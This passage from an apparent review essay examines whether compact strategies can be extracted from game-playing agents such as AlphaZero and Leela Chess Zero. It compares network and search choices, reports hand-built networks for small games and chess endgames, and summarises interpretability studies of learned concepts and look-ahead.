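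Even these agents probably fall short of a winning strategy. In Connect Four, the new agent made fewer errors when it looked further ahead, so its one-move choices still contained some. The Hex test is lenient because the Hex solver plays arbitrarily once it is losing, rather than choosing the most difficult defence. Testing against a single solver also covers only one reply in each position. For Connect Four, the solver is a better source of a winning strategy, and it evaluates any position in less than a second.

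### Strength that comes from search

An AlphaZero-style agent can contain several strategies. One plays the move with the highest probability according to the network. Another plays the move that leads to the position with the best network value. A third runs the full search, and its choices can change with the number of positions it examines. Anyone who extracts a strategy has to specify which of these they extracted.

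Zhou and Riis show how much the choices can differ, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's principles. They composed a pawn endgame that works like a small game of Nim. The network gave a losing pawn move a 50.4 per cent probability and the winning one 20.7 per cent. Its value estimates ranked the two moves correctly, giving White a 90.3 per cent chance of winning after the right move and 18.4 per cent after the wrong one. The search found the right move after examining a few positions. In another position, where White can force mate in two, the network preferred a different move, but the search found the mate after examining 15 positions.

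A decision tree fitted to the network's most probable moves would copy both mistakes. Fitting it to the search's moves would avoid them, but would require running a search for every training position. The tree would also have to reproduce the search's results without running a search.

Search doesn't always correct the network's mistakes. In a position from one of Leela's own games, White could force mate in five. The network gave the first move of the mate a probability of 16.5 per cent and another move 35.9 per cent. Leela examined more than a million positions without finding the mate, because its network directed the search elsewhere. A complete proof search would find such a mate.

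How much search contributes depends on the game. Boige and colleagues trained an agent that looks only one move ahead, and it played Connect Four and small-board Hex about as well as AlphaZero. In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, an agent trained the same way lost to MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program that ran 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when its search used that agent's value estimates instead of its own. The network and the search both contribute, so explaining only one of them leaves out part of the agent's play.

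### Strategies with no compact form

A strategy may also be too complicated for a short set of rules. Garrido Merchán tested this with ten networks written in the same way as the one for Nim, which is among them. For six small games, the model turned tactical rules into weights, solved the game exhaustively and added a stored move wherever the rules went wrong. Exhaustive checks then confirmed that all six networks play perfectly. The number of stored moves gives a rough idea of how much of each strategy the rules failed to capture:

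| Game | Positions | Stored moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles of up to 7 | 64 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 | 4,095 | 556 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |
| Othello, 4 × 4 | 45,387 | 2,537 |

For small Connect Four, the rules are correct in more than 99 per cent of positions, but without the 751 stored moves the network could still lose, as could the stick table that is 93 per cent correct. The number of stored moves needed also depends on the chosen rules. In a separate attempt, another language model needed only 367 for Dots and Boxes.

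Wythoff's game shows that whether a strategy is compact depends on the language used to write it. The game is played like two-pile Nim, except that a player may also take the same number of counters from both piles. A short formula gives the losing positions, in which the piles contain nφ and nφ² counters, both rounded down, where φ is the golden ratio and n is a whole number. But φ is irrational, and Garrido Merchán argues that no network of fixed size built from his components can apply the formula exactly for every n. This is the only game for which he proves that the number of stored moves must grow with the size of the game. For the other games, better rules might shrink the table of stored moves.

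His most striking results come from two chess endgames, for which he used no stored moves. Where mate in one was possible, the network for king and rook against king gave mate in 84.9 per cent of positions, and the queen network in all of them. In full games against the most troublesome replies, the rook network won only 0.57 per cent and the queen network 9.13 per cent. The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5 per cent of games. Across all positions, the rook network brought mate closer in only 6.99 per cent, and the queen network in 39.06 per cent.

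The attempt to derive good weights from a short list of tactics failed, but this does not show that the endgames lack compact strategies or that the networks were the wrong type. Janičić and colleagues verified seven rules that always win the rook endgame, although applying them takes some looking ahead. In a separate attempt, a language model wrote each position's distance to mate into the same kind of network, and the resulting networks mated from every winning position in both endgames, in at most 16 and 10 moves respectively.

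Nobody trained these networks, so the results are weak evidence about what training would produce. The successful networks show that suitable weights exist, but not that self-play would find them. The failures show the limits of one way of writing weights, and training might find better ones. The results are still relevant to testing trained agents, because they show that a perfect score on one-move tactics is almost no evidence that an agent can finish a long plan.

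Garrido Merchán attributes the failures to the lack of search, because his networks for standard Connect Four and Othello lost every game to opponents that looked three or four moves ahead. He writes in the abstract that such an opponent uses the same evaluation as the network, but the opponents in these experiments used separately written evaluations, so search was not the only difference. A Connect Four network produced by another language model won 26.55 per cent of its games against a different four-move search.

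In the Chomp games that Kong and colleagues recorded on the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 bars, an AlphaZero-style agent made a winning bite whenever one existed. On the 9 × 10 bar, which is smaller than the 10 × 10, it failed from the first move. Square bars have a simple strategy based on copying the opponent's bites, and no equally simple one is known for most rectangular bars. This fits the idea that agents learn compact strategies more easily. Yet the same type of network played 60 perfect games on the 10 × 11 bar after learning from the solver's moves, so network capacity was not what limited the unaided agent there.

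### What interpretability recovers instead

Researchers can also look inside a trained network for the concepts it uses. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that people might not know. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They found these directions by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed new to human chess.

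Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and did better on new positions. This is good evidence that people can learn something from a trained agent, though four players are too few to measure the effect precisely. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, so the test measured fidelity to the agent, not whether the moves were optimal. The concepts also give advice only for certain kinds of position, so a player who has mastered them still doesn't have a complete strategy.

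Other researchers have looked for the calculation behind a single move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's network with its search turned off. They altered the network's activations one square at a time and measured the effect on its chosen move. In some positions, the squares involved in the player's following move had an unusually large effect. A simple model could also predict that later move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Cruz found signs that the network's calculation covers several lines and extends up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position.

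These findings make the division between the network and its search less clear, because the network does some of the looking ahead itself. They are also evidence that a network without search can do more than react to immediate tactics. But a complete strategy must cover every reply the opponent could make, and following one or even several promising lines doesn't do that. In planning terms, the evidence shows that the network finds something like a weak plan, which works if the opponent answers as expected.
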